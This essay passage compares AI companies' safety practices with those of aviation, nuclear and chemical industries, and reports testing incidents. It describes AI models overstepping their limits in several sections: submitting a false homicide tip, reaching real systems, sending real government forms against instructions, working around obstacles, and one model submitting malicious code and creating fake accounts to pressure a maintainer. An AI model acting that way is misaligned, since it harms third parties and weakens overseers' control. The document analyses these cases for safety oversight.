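Vaughan's explanation is incomplete. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned his company six months earlier that a seal failure could kill the crew, so at least one person had not come to see the damage as normal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval and later wrote a book that put much more weight on pressure from managers. Gradual acceptance can explain more than four years of flights with a known fault, but pressure better explains what happened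 on the evening before the launch.

A second accident, the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, gave Vaughan's theory more support. A piece of insulating foam damaged a wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The inquiry drew heavily on Vaughan's work, so its investigators may have been primed to see the same pattern, but the records of earlier foam strikes predate the inquiry.

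The Challenger disaster casts serious doubt on the belief that computing would become safe if programmers adopted the culture of engineers. NASA's engineers had the habits that critics find missing in software: formal reviews, written justifications and a strong sense that lives depended on their work. These habits probably prevented many accidents, but they also gave the engineers good reasons, flight after flight, to accept a fault they should have fixed.

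### Who can stop the launch?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Challenger and other disasters to advise people who build AI. It warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install to reduce accidents. This point comes from Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers often think of culture as a sort of operating system.

In their view, culture affects which actions people regard as possible and proper. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, for example, and they accept that some kinds of team training have made this easier and improved safety. But someone who is allowed to object may still be unable to prevent an accident. Whether an objection succeeds depends on who has the authority to decide and whether the organisation is prepared to lose money or time.

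Thiokol's engineers spent hours raising objections with senior people. NASA's managers had said they would not launch against the company's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the flight. But that power belonged to Thiokol's managers, who were negotiating a new contract with NASA, not to the engineers who understood the seals.

Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its risk department tested what would happen if interest rates rose and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable, according to Kroll and colleagues. The bank then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

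Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a group member told to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the disagreement was only a role. They think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. If the critic lacks these, a company can point to the role as proof of careful scrutiny and carry on as before.

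The submarine USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. The US Navy had already begun the submarine safety programme that Nancy Leveson admires, but it was short of submarines during the Cold War, so it shortened Scorpion's overhaul and left out safety work to get the boat back to sea. Experts still disagree about why Scorpion sank, and the missing work may not have been the cause. But the case shows that people with enough authority can set aside a good safety programme when they are in a hurry.

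Kroll and colleagues mostly chose cases that ended badly. Plenty of organisations with hurried staff and powerless critics have presumably never had a disaster, and without counting them nobody can tell how much these faults raise the risk. Their argument is more convincing because different kinds of evidence support it. Zohar's supervisors changed their behaviour when their managers began to check on them, and chemists with the same training take more care in companies that demand it than in universities that don't. The software engineer was equally conscientious in both cases, but his colleagues acted on his crane warning, while his manager threatened to fire him over the insurance program.

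The authority to stop work helps only if somebody notices the danger and is willing to use that authority. Thiokol's managers were not willing. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again under pressure. Such a rule would have delayed the rushed update to hospital software until somebody had shown that it was safe, and the engineer who refused to release it would not have had to dare his manager to fire him.

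## AI companies measured against older safety practice

Leading AI companies talk about safety constantly, which complicates the claim that computing ignores it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes itself as an AI safety company, and OpenAI publishes a safety report with each major launch. Yet in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The same month, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models.

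Comparing AI companies' practices with those of airlines, chemical plants and nuclear operators is a useful way to judge how carefully the companies work, which the signatures and the employees' fears cannot show.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Aviation has one of the best systems for learning from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics about mistakes, including their own. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Analysts remove names from the reports and warn others about the hazards they describe.

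AI companies have no comparable system, although members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share some information about threats and flaws. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

In an automated test run by Anthropic on 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on random web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in the tip form, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

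During a test, an Anthropic AI model submitted a false homicide tip, which a spam filter caught before it reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the test and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

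Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. Nine days is slow by the standards of older industries, since an American chemical plant must start investigating a serious near miss within 48 hours. But the failure to notice is more worrying, because a company testing software on the open web may not know that it has bothered a stranger, whereas refinery staff would almost certainly notice an explosion.

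Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this case and others. Its models had run commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and accessed data that was supposed to cost money. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified every government agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names to protect their systems.

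More serious incidents had come to light in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a supposedly closed test environment connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, so these too went unnoticed for months. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached real systems during tests, and in September it published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

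Neither California's AI safety law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to report every near miss. The California law, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines these mainly as deaths, injuries and signs of a possible catastrophe. A false tip that landed in a spam folder would probably not qualify. Companies that sign the EU code promise to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

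Anthropic and OpenAI did better in this respect than BP did with its earlier chemical releases at Texas City. Publishing is also part of the reason they look worse than companies that disclose less. A confidential reporting system like aviation's would reduce this disadvantage and let a company learn about a rival's mistake before repeating it.

### Outside inspection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They can go almost anywhere without notice, and the owner cannot veto what they write.

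AI companies usually invite their inspectors and negotiate the terms. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has examined Anthropic's work several times. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's own assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model will pursue aims its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had relied solely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review; Anthropic removed nothing.

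METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A company with full control over its inspectors would probably have blocked that criticism.

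For its next assessment, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

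Other companies have also let outsiders examine their systems. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each relaxed some safety filters to allow the tests.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating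 AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR does not accept payment for its work, but that the companies give it access to their models.

The nearest precedent for METR's inspections of AI companies may be William Fairbairn's boiler association in Manchester, which was also voluntary and could only give advice. METR can at least publish unfavorable findings, within the limits a company sets, but a company that refuses to take part faces no inspection.

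In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Level 1 is the best current practice, and at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend that the most advanced companies soon be audited at level 2, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. Financial auditors routinely examine confidential accounts, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason to deny AI auditors access.

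Government inspectors are more independent, but they can also make mistakes. The UK's state AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during hacking exercises, which was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its own account in August and no longer connects such tests to the internet.

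### Who can stop the work?

American offshore oil companies must give every worker on a rig the authority to stop a job that poses an imminent danger. Regulators can also halt work. When a regulator grounds an airliner model, every airline must stop flying it, so none loses passengers to a rival still using that model.

Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on July 23, the same day it began reviewing records of them, after finding signs that Claude might have reached real systems (Anthropic's account of the incidents). In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But stopping a test costs a company much less than delaying a product.

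The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

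Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. However, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus. A false statement there could have led to legal trouble, so the delay was probably real. Its benefit is less certain, as forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

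Anthropic's February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy requires people including the chief executive and the board to approve major advances in capability, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and this version dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, executives similarly made the decision after receiving recommendations from a safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

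The dropped commitment resembled the advance rules that Kroll and colleagues recommend. The argument for dropping it was that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. The argument is serious, but it applies to almost any precaution that puts a company at a disadvantage, and the boiler-makers who competed with James Watt could have used it. It better supports a rule that binds every company. Amodei now wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

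The EU already has part of such a rule. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, though that would not stop a company from training or using the model elsewhere.

### Staff who raise concerns

Since 1978, American law has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems, and they can take their concerns straight to the regulator. Airline employees gained similar protection in 2000. Employers still retaliate sometimes, but a worker who loses a job for reporting a problem has a specific legal claim.

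AI employees had much less protection until recently. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024 after it became public, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. California's new law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report certain dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The law may do little for an engineer with an ordinary worry about a form-filling agent.

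In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published his reasons. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Robinson's view that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy has to go deeper than rules. OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week. Outsiders find such dismissals hard to judge, because even those made for a legitimate reason can frighten other employees into silence.

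AI researchers have bargaining power that gunpowder workers and most others in older industries lacked, because companies compete fiercely to hire them. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice (thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But resignations like Robinson's may leave a company with staff who are less concerned about safety.

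### Can a safety culture form before a disaster?

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, makes a longer case for the change of culture that Robinson calls for. He argues that audits and standards turn into box-ticking unless people care about safety, and that industries have usually developed safety cultures only after deaths. He wants AI companies to develop theirs sooner.

He expects this to be difficult. In a gunpowder mill the danger was always present, but the people who build AI seldom suffer from its failures. Many of the harms they worry about are rare or still in the future, so they have no daily routine, like checking a valve, to keep the danger in mind. Experts also disagree about which risks matter. Many AI developers come from universities that prize openness or start-ups that prize speed, and a company's early habits are hard to change.

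The history of other fields mostly supports Manheim. The disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal changed chemical engineering, and nothing comparable has happened in AI. But the molecular biologists at Asilomar acted before anybody was hurt, and the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which killed nobody. The slow response to the Therac-25 showed that even deaths do not always lead to prompt action.

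The EU has tried to write a safety culture into its code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The people they put in charge of severe risks should take a balanced approach to them, and the code suggests several signs that a company is succeeding:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
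- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage recklessness.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers every year how it protects whistleblowers, and does not retaliate against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

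Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter that contains this promise, and Meta refused to sign.

These signs are better than a general instruction to care about safety, because some of them leave evidence. A regulator could ask how many concerns employees raised last year and what the company did about them. The surveys are less reliable, for the same reasons that other safety climate questionnaires are. The code lists these signs as examples, so a company can choose other evidence.

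### Looking for hazards in advance

Like chemical plants, AI companies analyse risks in advance, but they concentrate on catastrophes. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers three threats, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical or biological weapons. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review done before the company uses a new model internally.

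Anthropic had written at length about catastrophe when one of its models sent the police a false tip through an ordinary web form. BP made the opposite mistake at its Texas City refinery by concentrating on everyday injuries rather than major accidents. Everyday incidents may be a better guide to the risk of catastrophe in AI than workers' falls are in refineries. Anthropic attributes most of the everyday incidents in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and a more capable model with the same habit could do far more damage.

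Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, asked why hazard analysis was not more common in AI. Their paper, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), draws on interviews with eight people, including the safety lead at a large self-driving car company, a start-up founder and several consultants. All eight thought it important to consider risks, but only one described a formal process that a company used and tracked.

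Interviewees gave several reasons why formal analysis was mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. It seemed slow, and some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards because they could become liable for what they found. One participant had invented a method that a company liked but found too complicated for its schedule. Software also changes so often that the analysis is never finished. At another firm, a designer missed the safety discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although designers often know most about how people will use a product.

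One company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This encouraged people to report hazards, but an employee whose warning led to a repair would presumably have received no bonus.

Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people through personal contacts, and suspected that fear of liability kept some from taking part. Those who agreed probably cared more about safety than most. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how large AI companies work now. The researchers conclude that engineers need quicker and more convenient tools. Such tools would help, but the finding about regulated industries suggests that many companies will not use even a good tool until somebody requires it.

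### An agent that fills in forms

Suppose a company is developing an AI agent that fills in official forms for its customers. In testing, it should complete a practice copy and stop before sending anything. Once on sale, it should send a form only after the customer has checked it. A team could go through each step with the guide words that chemical engineers use:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
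|---|---|---|---|
| Other than the practice copy: agent uses the real form | Practice copy fails to load | Government office receives a false application | Test computer cannot reach real sites; test ends if the copy is missing |
| More steps than intended: agent presses "send" | Agent expects another confirmation page | Form goes in before anyone has checked it | Only a person can send the form |
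| Invented facts as well as true ones | Customer left a question blank | Officials act on a false statement | Agent leaves the answer blank and asks the customer |
| Correction comes too late | Nobody knows the form went in | Error does harm for weeks | Customer gets a copy at once; recipient has a contact to call |

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two real cases. An unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step but submitted forms several times because it expected one more page.

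The team would then check whether one fault could defeat two safeguards. If the same model fills in the form and decides whether the site is real, one error could defeat both. Removing the agent's access to the "send" button is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction not to send.

Trevor Kletz's advice to remove a hazard rather than guard against it works well in testing, and Anthropic followed it by cutting off internet access. The advice is harder to follow in a product that people buy to send forms. If customers send 100,000 forms a day and one in 10,000 contains a serious fabrication, officials will receive ten false statements a day. The company might let the agent renew library cards on its own but require a person to approve anything addressed to a court or the police.

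None of this requires a theory of how the model works internally. Such a table is easier to write after the incidents than before them, but asking ordinary questions about forms would have revealed the gap in the instructions for the Philadelphia test.

### The discipline that AI companies left out

System safety specialists think this kind of omission is typical of AI companies, which in their view have borrowed the word "safety" and ignored the engineering discipline that already used it. Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that research called "AI safety" has concentrated on the model itself, including its goals and training data, and neglected the people and institutions around it. He builds on Nancy Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety.

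One of his examples is a Tesla that crashed into a lorry in Florida in 2016 while its Autopilot was steering, killing the driver. The car could not recognise a lorry crossing its path. Investigators also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Better image recognition would have fixed only the first problem.

Dobbe sets out four conditions for controlling any process safely. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs:

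1. A goal that includes the safety limits.
2. The ability to affect what happens.
3. A way to observe the current state.
4. An accurate model of how the process behaves.

The form-filling incidents violated different conditions. The Philadelphia test did not meet the first condition, because its limits did not mention forms. The Claude model that expected another confirmation page had a limit that covered forms, but it did not meet the fourth condition because it was wrong about how the website worked. More training in honesty might not have prevented that mistake.

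Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, criticises AI companies for calling general-purpose models safe without saying what the models are for. She argues that nobody can properly assess such a claim. Engineers assess a system for a defined use and setting, such as the brakes on a particular train. Khlaaf wants AI companies to specify the conditions in which a system should work and analyse the hazards under those conditions.

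Both critics would also be wary of looking for a single cause. After its models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company later retreated from that statement. A system safety analysis would have treated the internet connection, the models' behaviour, the arrangement with the testing partner and the months in which the incidents went undetected as parts of the same accident.

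### The companies' reply

AI companies reply that their hazards are new. An AI model sometimes looks for a way around whatever stops it, unlike a valve, which can stick but does not search for another way to move the liquid. In the UK institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Traditional hazard analysis barely covers components that do this. Companies also cannot list everything a general-purpose model should and should not do, and training can change its behaviour in ways they did not predict. They have therefore had to invent their own tests and safeguards.

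They also say that they publish more than the law requires, which is true of Anthropic's October report and much of what METR has released. In a public exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model, applying strict biology filters and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to the company's huge purchases of computing power and its abandoned commitment to pause.

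The argument that AI is too new for older safety practice is strongest for misalignment and weakest for everyday products. Hospitals, police forces and benefits offices existed long before AI, and a company can ask what happens when one of them receives a false statement even if it doesn't know why a model would make one. Chemical engineers also faced reactions nobody had run before, which is partly why they developed systematic methods. Security specialists have decades of experience with opponents who look for a way in.

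When a company publishes more than the law requires, that is better evidence that it means well than that it has its risks under control. A company that reports its own failures gives outsiders information they can use against it, and few chemical firms did this before governments required it. But a voluntary report covers only what the company noticed and chose to include. In October, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.
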